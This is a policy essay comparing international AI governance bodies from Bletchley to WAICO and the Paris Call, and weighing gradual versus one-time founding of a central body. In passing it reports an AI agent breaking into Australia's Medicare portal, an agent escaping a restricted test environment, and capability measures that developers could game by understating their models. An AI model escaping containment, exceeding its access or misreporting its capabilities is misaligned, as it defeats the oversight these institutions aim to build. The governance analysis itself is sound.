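Testers can agree on a method without first deciding who is in charge, but this is harder for bodies that set norms or write rules, because governments judge them partly by who founded them. Since 2023, governments have started a series of summits, a code for companies, a European treaty, a UN forum and an organization in Shanghai. Their texts rarely contradict one another, but the United States and China increasingly back different bodies. A bigger problem for catastrophic risk is that almost none of these initiatives obliges developers to do anything.

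The table grades each step on the scale of Biermann and colleagues, from synergistic through cooperative to conflictive.

| Step | Who joined | Who stayed out | What it binds anyone to do | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G7 Hiroshima code, October 2023 | The G7, later about 20 reporting organizations | China, Russia | Nothing; reports are voluntary | Cooperative |
| Bletchley summit, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China | Russia | Nothing | Cooperative |
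| Seoul summit, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU; 16 companies | China's government | Nothing; companies made voluntary promises | Cooperative |
| Council of Europe convention, September 2024 | The EU, Britain, the United States and others | China, Russia | Protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law, once ratified | Cooperative |
| Global Digital Compact, September 2024 | UN members, without a vote | Nobody by vote | Nothing | Closest to synergistic |
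| Paris summit, February 2025 | About 60 countries, including China | United States, Britain | Nothing | Cooperative, with a first sign of conflict |
| New Delhi summit, February 2026 | More than 80 countries, including the United States and China | No leading AI power | Nothing | Cooperative |
| UN Global Dialogue, July 2026 | Nearly 170 states | About two dozen states | Nothing | Cooperative |
| World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), July 2026 | 29 countries, later 38 | United States and its main allies | Take part in an organization that sets no limits on AI | Conflictive in its backers, cooperative in its norms |
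| Paris Call, November 2026 | Six countries and ten companies | United States, China, Google, Meta | Nothing | Cooperative |

### The summits from Bletchley to New Delhi

At the Bletchley summit, the United States and China signed the same statement on the dangers of frontier AI. No later summit has produced a statement focused on severe risk that both countries signed.

Six months later in Seoul, 27 countries and the EU agreed to work on shared thresholds for severe risks. China took part but did not sign. In a more important document, sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google and China's Zhipu AI, promised to publish safety frameworks, to define what level of risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. California law and the EU's code of practice now require similar frameworks from the developers they cover. This is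 probably the best example of one forum helping another, although the lawmakers might have had the same idea without Seoul.

About 60 countries signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI at France's AI Action Summit in Paris in 2025. The United States and Britain refused for nearly opposite reasons. US Vice President JD Vance warned at the summit against excessive regulation. The British government complained that the statement did not adequately address national security, so its refusal was not a rejection of governing severe risks.

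India named the 2026 meeting in New Delhi the AI Impact Summit. The US government endorsed the closing declaration, even though Kratsios rejected global governance of AI at the same summit. It could do both because the declaration was voluntary and very general. Companies pledged in New Delhi to share anonymized statistics on how people use AI and to improve testing in more languages. These pledges are useful but less demanding than the promise companies made in Seoul to hold back models that were too dangerous.

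The number of signatories to the summit declarations nearly tripled in just over two years, and the later declarations called for less on severe risk. This is hard to call a conflict, since they don't stop anyone from keeping the Seoul promises. But political leaders no longer have a regular meeting devoted to catastrophic risk.

### A code for companies and a treaty for states

The G7 published its Hiroshima code two days before the Bletchley summit. The code lists eleven actions for developers of advanced AI, such as testing for risks before release, protecting model weights and sharing information about incidents. The G7 has no permanent staff, so the OECD built a reporting system, which opened in 2025. Companies answer a questionnaire about how they manage risks, and the OECD publishes the answers without auditing them.

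The G7 and the OECD divided the work sensibly, with the G7 agreeing on the code and the OECD collecting the reports. Among countries that belong to both, this comes close to synergistic fragmentation. China and Russia belong to neither, so the code gets a lower grade when countries outside both groups are included.

The Council of Europe is a human rights organization of 46 states, separate from the EU. The EU, Britain and the United States were among the signatories of its AI treaty, according to *Western Powers Sign AI Treaty*. The treaty takes effect once five signatories, including at least three Council members, ratify it, and it binds only the states that ratify it.

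The Council of Europe's *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) is the only text in the table that creates legal duties about AI itself. Parties must make sure that public authorities respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when they use AI. For private companies, each party can apply the convention's rules directly or take other suitable measures. Parties must also consider whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban.

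The convention's exclusions make it much less useful against catastrophic risk. It leaves out national defense, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also excludes most research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Lawyers could dispute whether that exception covers an internal agent like the one that broke into Australia's Medicare portal.

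### A forum for every government

The UN General Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact as part of a larger package. Russia had proposed an amendment to keep the UN out of matters within states' domestic jurisdiction, but the Assembly voted 143 to 7 not to consider it. The Compact is not binding, but the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance both originated in it, so neither had to compete for a mandate.

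The first Dialogue drew more than 4,200 participants to Geneva, according to *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an article on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the *European Journal of International Law*. The article describes the Dialogue as a place to compare the approaches of the G7, the OECD and other groups, and to connect them where possible. The Dialogue does not replace any of them. The General Assembly created it by consensus, but the United States later voted against the scientific panel.

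In Geneva, governments did not agree on what AI governance should protect. The EU, Australia and Uruguay referred to human rights law in their statements. The Group of 77 and China, a large coalition of developing countries, did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom. Japan and Türkiye did not mention human rights either, and Uruguay belongs to the Group of 77, so the division was not simply between the West and everyone else.

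Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) says participants wanted to move from abstract ethics to concrete implementation. According to EJIL: Talk!, universal access to AI was the only recurring theme that could lead to real commitments, and the statements contained very little on which forum should keep AI development from threatening peace or security. The Dialogue has brought more states into the discussion but has not made any of them responsible for severe risks.

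### The organization in Shanghai

China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) a year before the signing in Shanghai. Stan reports that the 29 founders include Russia, Brazil, Serbia, Belarus, Cuba and Venezuela, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) reports that eight more governments, including Vietnam, Iran, Tanzania and Georgia, signed on 30 and 31 July 2026. By mid-August, 38 governments had signed.

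Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reports that China's legislature voted on 6 November to ratify the agreement founding WAICO. China was the first member to do so, and a foreign ministry spokesman quoted by Xinhua said it would now work to get the organization running. WAICO therefore has a founding treaty but no record of work.

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organization that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. According to a Xinhua report of 19 July, it will work mainly on three things:

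- training, joint research and technical help, so that developing countries benefit from AI;
- matching countries that need AI with those that can supply it, and encouraging open-source development;
- supporting the UN's role, including by carrying out the Global Digital Compact.

The same report says that membership will not affect a country's cooperation with others or put "unnecessary constraints" on its AI development. A body that gives its members this assurance is unlikely to become a strict regulator of frontier AI. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) lists WAICO's main functions as harmonizing technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open source. The RCC is a group of mostly post-Soviet communications authorities, and six of its members helped found WAICO.

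The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, attended the signing. In Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), he calls WAICO a "natural development" of an AI governance initiative that President Xi Jinping proposed in 2023. His presence is good evidence that he did not want to treat WAICO as a rival. It is weaker evidence of the views of the UN's member states, which disagree on most AI governance questions.

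In August, the US government was drafting a letter to tell 35 countries that they could not belong to both the American and the Chinese camps, according to ChinaTechNews' *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026). China had submitted a paper to the UN in July on "digital sovereignty", the principle that each country may choose its own path in digital technology. A commentary in China's *Economic Daily* (2026) presents WAICO as a response to badly fragmented governance. Supporters of a central body might object that WAICO adds to the fragmentation, because it is one more institution and the United States, the world's leading AI power, is not in it.

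### A return to safety in Paris

On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Less than two years earlier, France had left "safety" out of the name of its own summit. The signers promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to have outside testing "where appropriate", according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). They set no deadlines or common limits on risk.

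The Paris Call fills part of the gap that the summits left, and it does not contradict WAICO's agreement. But it includes six countries, fewer than a quarter of the number that signed at Bletchley, and it does not include Google or Meta, two of the largest developers. If either company had a serious incident, it would have no reason under the Call to alert the others.

### Who was missing, and what the coding studies found

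WAICO is attractive partly because earlier initiatives left many countries out. The UN report *Governing AI for Humanity* estimates that only the G7 members took part in all seven leading initiatives, and it counts 118 countries that took part in none. The seven were the AI principles of the OECD and the G20, the drafting of the Council of Europe convention, a declaration of the Global Partnership on AI (a group of mostly advanced economies founded in 2020), a G7 ministers' statement, and the Bletchley and Seoul texts.

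Only G7 members could have taken part in all seven initiatives, because one was a G7 statement. It is much more informative that 118 countries, or 61% of the UN's members, took part in none. China took part in two, the G20 principles and Bletchley. Several countries that later joined WAICO, such as Laos, Pakistan and Tanzania, took part in none.

Political scientists have also tried to map the field systematically. *The Birth of the AI Regime Complex* (Geith) uses a new dataset to track the scale, diversity, density and hierarchy of international AI institutions from 2015 to 2024. *The AI governance regime complex* (Geith 2026) describes the field similarly and compares it with other transnational issues. In a related 2025 paper, Geith and two co-authors coded more than a hundred institutions and found no hierarchy, a concentration in Europe and only weak differences in what the institutions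 do. Such a field is more likely to suffer from duplication than from open conflict. But the paper maps how institutions relate to one another, not what they value, and its data end before WAICO and the Dialogue.

Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, looked at values too. They coded fifteen instruments and institutions from public documents, and asked three things about each:

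- Membership: how a state gets in, and how broad the membership is, from 0 for a narrow club to 1 for a universal body.
- Formality: one point each for a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership.
- Orientation: how much weight the founding text gives to various principles, each scored 0, 0.5 or 1. The index is sovereignty plus development plus openness, minus rights and safety.

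WAICO scored +2 on this index and the EU's AI Act scored −2. Guey and colleagues found that only WAICO and China's own 2023 initiative combined universal membership with a clear orientation toward sovereignty and development. They concluded that WAICO would fill a position no established global body held, and that a second center of AI governance was forming around it.

The index shows differences in emphasis, which do not necessarily mean conflict. A body would score 0 whether it gave full weight to sovereignty, development, rights and safety or no weight to any of them. The scores also depend on the judgment of the researchers, who had not yet tested whether other coders would agree. Still, the eight bodies that lean toward rights and safety average 3.4 out of 5 for formality, while the other seven average 1.9, so countries that wanted development first had fewer working institutions to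 turn to.

### Checking the forecasts against the founding agreement

In June 2026, a month before the signing, Guey and colleagues gave WAICO's proposed design 1 out of 5 for formality. According to Xinhua, the agreement sets out the organization's structure, decision procedures and membership rules. With a charter, decision rules and named members, WAICO would now score at least 3, the same as the Hiroshima process, although only on paper.

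They also made three predictions, which have held up fairly well:

- Members would mostly be developing countries that Western-led bodies had left out. Of the 29 founders, 22 are African or Asian. This was not a blind forecast, since reports about the invited regions had already appeared.
- WAICO would not require members to share political values. The official descriptions stress sovereign equality and mutual respect, and mention no test of a country's political system.
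- Few members would also belong to the Global Partnership on AI. At least two do, Brazil and Serbia, and Serbia hosted the partnership's ministers in 2024. The partnership has 44 members since it joined forces with the OECD, so a random group of 38 UN members would include about nine of them (38 × 44/193).

Guey and colleagues consider three possible roles for WAICO: a competitor to the Western clubs, a complement to the UN, or a place where developing countries agree on a common position before they go to larger forums. They think the evidence favors the last. WAICO would have much the same members in all three roles, so the next UN Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, will be a better test. WAICO is working as a caucus if its members arrive with joint proposals, and competing with the UN if they start sending junior officials to New York and ministers to Shanghai.

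### Rivalry without much contradiction

One body can undercut another by imposing contradictory duties, drawing away its members or using up the time and money it needs. Contradictory legal duties are almost impossible in this field at present. Of the fifteen instruments that Guey and colleagues coded, only the EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe convention contain binding rules about AI. Only one of the 105 possible pairs could therefore put a government or company under incompatible obligations, and the EU adopted one of those two texts and has signed the other. This kind of compatibility is easy to achieve because the other thirteen instruments impose no binding rules about AI.

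Shared vocabulary is also weak evidence that the bodies complement one another. WAICO's agreement calls for "safe" AI, as the summit declarations do, but Guo and Zhang found that the same words lead to different procedures. In their analysis of official texts, the most influential terms concerned certification in the EU network, generated content and its labeling in the Chinese network, and areas of use such as education, employment and finance in the American network. Cross-references are somewhat better evidence, since WAICO's members have at least committed themselves to the UN's Compact. Those members include Russia, Belarus, Iran and Sudan, four of the seven states that had voted for Russia's attempt to amend the package.

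Governments have so far been able to join bodies on both sides. Georgia has signed both the Council of Europe convention and the WAICO agreement, and Brazil and Serbia take part in both the Global Partnership and WAICO. The American letter would end this for some countries if Washington sent and enforced it. Overlapping membership is one of the few remaining links between the two groups, and a government that has to choose may lose access to training, standards meetings or technology on the other side. By the criteria of Biermann and colleagues, the main actors already support different institutions, but the norms remain mostly compatible.

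The United States expressed disagreement by refusing to sign the Paris statement, but its refusal did not undercut the countries that signed, because the statement gave them no duties that depended on American participation.

### How the verdict differs by function

The bodies have complemented one another on political norms at a very general level. The Compact led to the Dialogue, the OECD collects reports for the G7, and WAICO's founders endorse the Compact. The norms about severe risk were most specific in Seoul. Since then, only the Paris Call, which has a small group of signers, has addressed them.

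The bodies have been more useful to one another on access to AI. The Dialogue gives poorer countries a place to say what they need, and WAICO could supply some of the training and technology. Rivalry between Washington and Beijing might even help if it leads them to offer more, but it would hurt if either made countries give up one source of help to receive another. WAICO has barely begun, so this judgment is based on its design rather than its results.

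A real conflict could develop over technical standards. If WAICO aligned its members' standards with those of existing organizations such as the International Organization for Standardization, it would spread common methods to countries that had no part in writing them. If it wrote different standards, developers might face two sets of tests, and countries using one set would have little reason to trust results from the other.

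Open models could cause a more serious clash. WAICO wants to encourage open-source AI, which makes sense for countries that can't afford to build their own. But a body that tried to contain a dangerous capability would want some models to stay closed. The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists both open AI models and safe, secure and trustworthy AI among the Dialogue's themes, so this is not simply a dispute between China and the West. The two aims are compatible for most models, but governments have yet to agree on the exceptions.

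Existing agreements on incident warnings have been ineffective. OpenAI had signed the Seoul commitments, and the Hiroshima code already asked developers to share information about incidents with governments, yet Australia got no early warning of the Medicare breach. No rival institution interfered. Neither the existing agreements nor the Paris Call sets a deadline, so a company could wait for weeks, as OpenAI did, without clearly breaking its promise.

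Almost no binding limits on frontier developers exist, so the bodies have little to complement or undercut in that area. Guey and colleagues highlight the nearly empty position that WAICO would fill, but their table also has a completely empty one, for a body with universal membership that leans toward rights and safety. None of the four universal bodies leans that way, and the eight bodies that do all have breadth scores of 0.6 or lower. The UN's Dialogue and panel come closest, with an orientation of 0. This gap would exist without WAICO, which was never meant to fill it.

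## Should a central body be built gradually or founded at a single moment?

Some people who want a central body to govern dangerous AI would start with a weak institution and strengthen it over the years. Others would prepare a strong one and found it when a crisis makes governments willing.

The gradual strategy assumes that small commitments lead to larger ones. Governments begin with something undemanding, such as sharing incident reports, which produces data, trained officials and a habit of reporting. Each government also sees the others keep small promises, so it takes less risk when it makes a larger one. If this is right, weak bodies should gain powers as they gain experience.

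Supporters of founding a central body at a single moment expect that starting small will make a strong body harder to create later. While diplomats practice on small tasks, companies invest and governments build their plans around a technological lead, so both have more to lose from limits each year. A weak agreement also lets politicians say that they have dealt with the problem. If these supporters are right, we would expect weak bodies to mostly stay weak and strong ones to appear soon after a shock.

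Matthijs Maas's book on AI governance, which Chesterman reviews, draws on an older version of this dilemma, described by David Collingridge in 1980: acting early on a technology is easy but uncertain, while waiting makes the risks clearer and the remedies more expensive. Those who favor building a central body gradually would act early and lightly, whereas those who favor founding it at a single moment accept the wait but want a plan ready when it ends.

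### Trade, atomic energy and ozone

After the Second World War, governments planned an International Trade Organization to work alongside the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. Fifty-three countries signed its charter in Havana in March 1948. The charter covered employment, investment, commodity prices and cartels as well as tariffs, so many American interest groups found something in it to oppose. Congress never approved it, and the Truman administration gave up seeking approval in December 1950.

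That left the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which governments had negotiated in 1947 as a stopgap. Its staff formally belonged to an interim commission for the organization that never came into being. Members tried again in 1955 to found a proper organization, and Congress again failed to approve it. The WTO did not open until 1995.

The failure of the 1948 trade charter fits the founders' theory quite well. Governments agreed on the Monetary Fund and the World Bank in July 1944, during the war, but the trade charter came almost four years later. The charter was also much broader, though, so timing may not have been the main problem.

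The founding of the WTO in 1995 only partly fits the gradualists' theory. Negotiators had decades of practice by then, but the United States and the European Community also put pressure on other countries by withdrawing from the old GATT. Countries that wanted guaranteed access to American and European markets then had to join the WTO and accept nearly all of its agreements.

For atomic energy, the United States began by proposing a strong central body. Under the Baruch Plan of June 1946, an international authority would have owned or managed all dangerous atomic activity, and no country could have vetoed the punishment of a violator. The United States would have given up its bombs only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union, which was building its own bomb, wanted the weapons banned first and refused to give up the veto. A UN commission approved the plan that December by ten votes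 to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it never took effect.

The Baruch Plan was close to a pure test of founding a central body at a single moment, since it proposed a full design ten months after Hiroshima. It failed because the two strongest states wanted different things. According to Vermeer, some American policymakers thought their nuclear monopoly might last indefinitely, which would have made a compromise look unnecessary. The monopoly ended in 1949, when the Soviet Union tested a bomb.

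President Eisenhower proposed a weaker plan, Atoms for Peace, in 1953, and the IAEA followed in 1957. Most of its inspection powers came later, through the Non-Proliferation Treaty. By the time that treaty took effect in 1970, there were five nuclear-armed states instead of one, and the two largest had built tens of thousands of warheads. Vermeer cites an assessment that Atoms for Peace probably sped up the spread of nuclear weapons but also produced many of the most important controls. An AI body that started by sharing the technology and added limits later could have the same effect.

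The ozone regime grew much faster. The Vienna Convention of March 1985 asked governments only to cooperate on research and exchange information. Two months later, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The Montreal Protocol, which set binding cuts in industrial chemicals that deplete ozone, came 30 months after the convention. The hole alarmed the public, but its cause was still unproven, so the negotiators officially left it out of their calculations. Conclusive evidence that the chemicals had caused it came soon afterward and helped bring about the stricter cuts of 1990.

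| Body | Powers at birth | Powers ten years on | What drove the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GATT, 1947 | Fixed tariff limits; members discussed complaints together | Expert panels heard complaints, but a losing government could block the ruling | Experience with disputes; Congress prevented anything stronger |
| IAEA, 1957 | Promoted nuclear energy; inspected only what governments submitted | Standard inspection rules, still limited to facilities that governments submitted | More reactors; French and Chinese bomb tests |
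| Ozone convention, 1985 | Research and exchange of information | Binding phase-outs, a fund for poorer countries and a procedure for violations | Stronger evidence, cheaper substitutes and US pressure |
| WTO, 1995 | Rulings that the loser could not block, with a right of appeal | The same powers, used in more than 300 complaints, but few new rules | Heavy use of the courts; deadlock in negotiations |

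A body can lose powers as well as gain them. The United States blocked the appointment of new judges to the WTO's appeals body, which could no longer hear cases from December 2019.

All three fields ended up with stronger institutions than they started with, but they are weak evidence for gradualism because they are famous cases precisely because their institutions grew. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 started weak and stayed that way. It bans a whole class of weapons, but more than fifty years after it opened for signature it still has no inspectorate. The Soviet Union signed it and then expanded a huge secret weapons program. Talks on inspections collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft.

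It is also hard to tell whether early cooperation caused the later powers. Washington and Moscow both wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb, which could explain the stronger inspections without any growth in trust. The ozone case is better evidence for the gradualists, because the data governments and scientists collected changed what governments were willing to accept. The ozone treaties also gave members a regular meeting with the power to tighten limits, whereas the bioweapons convention's review conferences can't impose inspections.

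### Do major institutions need a catastrophe?

Chesterman calls it a "harsh truth" that major change in global institutions requires a crisis. The League of Nations followed the First World War and the United Nations the Second. He traces the IAEA to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and the taboo against chemical weapons to the trenches of Ypres and Passchendaele. He allows that swift action is sometimes possible, as with the Montreal Protocol. But he thinks the prospects for action on AI look worse than on climate change, where action is difficult even though scientists fairly clearly agree about the problem.

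The dates weaken some of these examples, because a catastrophe may convince people that something is intolerable long before governments agree on a body to police it. The IAEA opened twelve years after Hiroshima. Armies first used poison gas on a large scale in 1915 and governments banned its use in 1925, but the inspectorate for chemical weapons did not exist until 1997.

The list also suffers from selection bias, because anyone who starts with a twentieth-century institution and looks back for a crisis will nearly always find a recent one. A fair test would also count crises that produced no strong institution and institutions that needed no crisis. COVID-19 killed millions of people, yet the pandemic agreement adopted in May 2025 gives the World Health Organization no power to order any country to do anything. The World Trade Organization, by contrast, didn't follow a catastrophe.

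The backward view can be misleading, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose that 40 of 100 international problems produce a crisis, and that governments create a strong body after 8 of those crises and for 2 of the 60 problems without a crisis.

| | Strong body founded | No strong body | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis | 8 | 32 | 40 |
| No crisis | 2 | 58 | 60 |

In this example, a crisis preceded eight of the ten strong bodies, but only 20% of crises led to one. A historian who studied only the strong bodies would miss the crises that produced none. A crisis still makes a strong body much more likely, since the rate without one is about 3%, but nobody could count on a crisis to produce one.

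With AI, the first catastrophe might also leave nobody able to respond. If that were true of one first catastrophe in five, the chance that it would lead to a strong body would fall from 20% to 16%. The world would then be more likely to lose its ability to respond than to gain the institution. This is a decisive objection to waiting for a catastrophe, but not to preparing for one. Most people who favor founding the body at a single moment would say they want a design ready so that a smaller shock is enough to create it.

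The ozone hole was a shock of this smaller kind, since it was frightening and visible but had not yet killed many people. The AI incidents of 2026 have drawn some of the same kind of attention. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) reports that 135 leaders raised concerns about AI at that year's UN General Assembly, up from three in 2017.

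However, there may never be one obvious moment to found a central body. In the lecture *The Silent Consensus*, Ball (2026), OpenAI's head of strategic futures, describes the rush that autumn to fix serious software flaws that AI systems had found, and predicts that more emergencies will follow. Ball expects governments to make much of their AI policy during these overlapping emergencies. Officials who are busy fixing the latest flaws have little time to design an institution, so it helps to have a founding text ready.

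### A framework within a year

On 23 November 2026, António Guterres called for a global framework at the end of an AI safety summit that the United Nations held with Barbados in Bridgetown. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he urged governments to develop the framework within a year and to put credible, independent oversight in place. The UN's own account, which allAfrica (2026) carried, quotes a softer request, that governments "begin discussions" on the framework. That account describes a common foundation for AI safety made up of agreed precautions and standards, similar testing methods, a minimum of openness from developers, outside scrutiny of the most advanced models, and help for countries that could not manage all this alone.

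The call therefore sets a deadline, as a plan to found a body at a single moment would, but most of what it asks for could be introduced gradually. According to Xinhua's Chinese-language report on the summit, Guterres said that no single model of managing AI risk suits every country, and he asked for comparable evaluations and common terms so that countries could work together. He also wanted more openness about serious incidents and near misses. Governments could agree to most of this without creating a new agency. Independent oversight of advanced models is the exception, because somebody would need the right to examine them.

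A year is possible. The Montreal Protocol was negotiated in nine months, though the negotiators were building on years of earlier work. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, 38 days after making the call, so he will be gone for most of the year. Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026), in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, describe how the UN moved under him from ethical principles to a scientific panel and a global dialogue, and they see the choice of his successor as critical. A gradual strategy is vulnerable to changes in leadership because each new leader has to decide whether to take the next step.

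The most immediate result was the Bridgetown Call to Action, which asks governments, companies and foundations to invest more in the Global South's AI capacity. President Macron also told the Bridgetown summit that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the voluntary Paris Call, up from six countries and ten companies two weeks earlier. He argued that companies should have to agree to its principles to get access to markets. If governments required this, the voluntary promise would become closer to a binding rule, which is how gradualists hope such promises will develop.

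Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 could provide a place to negotiate. Britain's plan to use it to seek a global agreement predates Guterres's call by two months (Stanciuc, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, 2026). The proposed agreement, the Manchester Compact, would ask for incident reports, outside safety checks and a way for people to step in when an AI system goes wrong, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center of 2027 G20 Presidency* (2026). The British government wants this agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law at home (Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, 2026). If the talks stall, Britain could end up with neither. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that the plan needs both the United States and China, and the American position makes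 a strict text unlikely.

### Limits that companies set for themselves

A week after Guterres's call, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. A company would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each limit. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up human control.

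Vermeer notes that Altman suggested an international body like the IAEA in 2023. That year, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* also called for people around the world to decide democratically on the bounds for AI systems, though the company did not yet know how to do this. The 2026 proposal starts with agreement among companies instead. It fits the gradual strategy because it needs no treaty and its limits would change with experience.

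OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it had to choose among eight equally likely next words. Better models have lower scores, so a limit would be a minimum score. If companies set it at 7, a developer whose next model was on course for 6.5 would have to stop until it could show, for example, that people could still monitor what the model did. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had argued for shared limits of this kind a week earlier, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026).

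Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that the proposal does not set the first limit, name anyone to check compliance or specify what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls it "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". This is a little harsh, since a limit that may be loosened later can still stop a company today, but only once companies have agreed on a number.

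In Anthropic's reply of 4 December, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published the company's scores and offered to work on shared measures, but described drawbacks in this one. The score measures only the raw model, before the later training that teaches it to solve problems and act as an assistant. Companies could therefore stay within the limit and still make their systems more capable by doing more of that later training. The measure is also easy to game. Unlike on most tests, a company would gain by making its model look less capable than it is, for example by keeping text that resembles the test out of the model's training.

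This exchange happened within two weeks and gave outsiders data that companies rarely share. Gradualists hope for this kind of progress. Anthropic has gone further in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which reports how much of the company's research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents and how it divides its computing power. Anthropic also plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company and check such figures.

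Competition remains a problem because a company that expects to lose ground by pausing alone has a reason to set limits too loose to constrain it. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped a restricted test environment, and it says the pause had "a real competitive cost". Several developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Nvidia, have since signed ten principles for responsible development (LaCasse, *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, 4 December). These principles, which came out of separate talks that began two months earlier, are also voluntary.

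### Combining the two strategies

A framework treaty is a middle course between a slow start and a complete design. It sets out goals, definitions and a regular meeting of the members, who then add binding protocols one at a time. For AI, the treaty could oblige members to report serious incidents, with protocols on testing and training limits to follow. The ozone and climate regimes were both built this way. The climate regime has had a framework convention since 1992 and several later agreements, yet global emissions are still well above their 1992 level. A framework makes strict rules easier to add, but it doesn't make governments want them. Governments could at least set a date for the first protocol and let a majority adopt technical limits.

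Another option is to draft the strict text before governments are ready to adopt it. The convention on early notification of nuclear accidents took only five months after Chernobyl, partly because the IAEA had published guidelines in early 1985. The founders of the United Nations also started from a draft, which the main wartime allies had prepared at Dumbarton Oaks in 1944. MIRI's proposed treaty on superintelligence is a draft of this kind for AI, though no government has sponsored it. Several drafts for different emergencies would help, because a text about training limits would be little use after a leak of model weights. A draft can't remove a conflict of interest, as the Baruch Plan showed, but it can save months when governments' interests briefly coincide.

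Governments could also agree in advance on triggers, which are conditions that bring a stricter rule into force. This would let them bargain before they know which country or company will face the restriction first.

| Type of trigger | Possible rule for AI | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Event | If an AI system escapes its developer's control and causes serious harm, similar systems pause for 30 days | The harm has already happened, and the developer may dispute the facts |
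| Measured capability | If a model passes an agreed limit before monitoring methods reach a set standard, training stops | Developers can game the measure, and it may go out of date |
| Membership | Strict limits begin once states with 80% of the computing power have joined | One large state can keep the limits from ever starting |

On the UN panel's 2025 figures, the 80% rule could take effect without China but not without the United States. The 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests set a stricter condition, requiring 44 named states to ratify it. Several of them, including the United States and China, have not, so the treaty has never entered into force. If a trigger is based on events or capabilities, someone must also decide whether the condition has been met, and members should choose that person or committee in advance.

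The test ban treaty is not in force, but its interim body, a preparatory commission, has built a network of more than 300 monitoring stations and detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017. An interim AI office could likewise start collecting incident reports and comparing tests of AI systems while governments argued about its permanent powers.

The interim arrangement risks lasting for decades, as the GATT did for 47 years. A review date helps only if members have to make a decision on it. For example, they could give the office three years and agree at the start what to check: how many serious incidents were reported to it within 72 hours, how many developers gave its testers access, and whether any government acted on a warning. At the end of the three years, they would have to vote to strengthen the office, renew it as it is, or close it.
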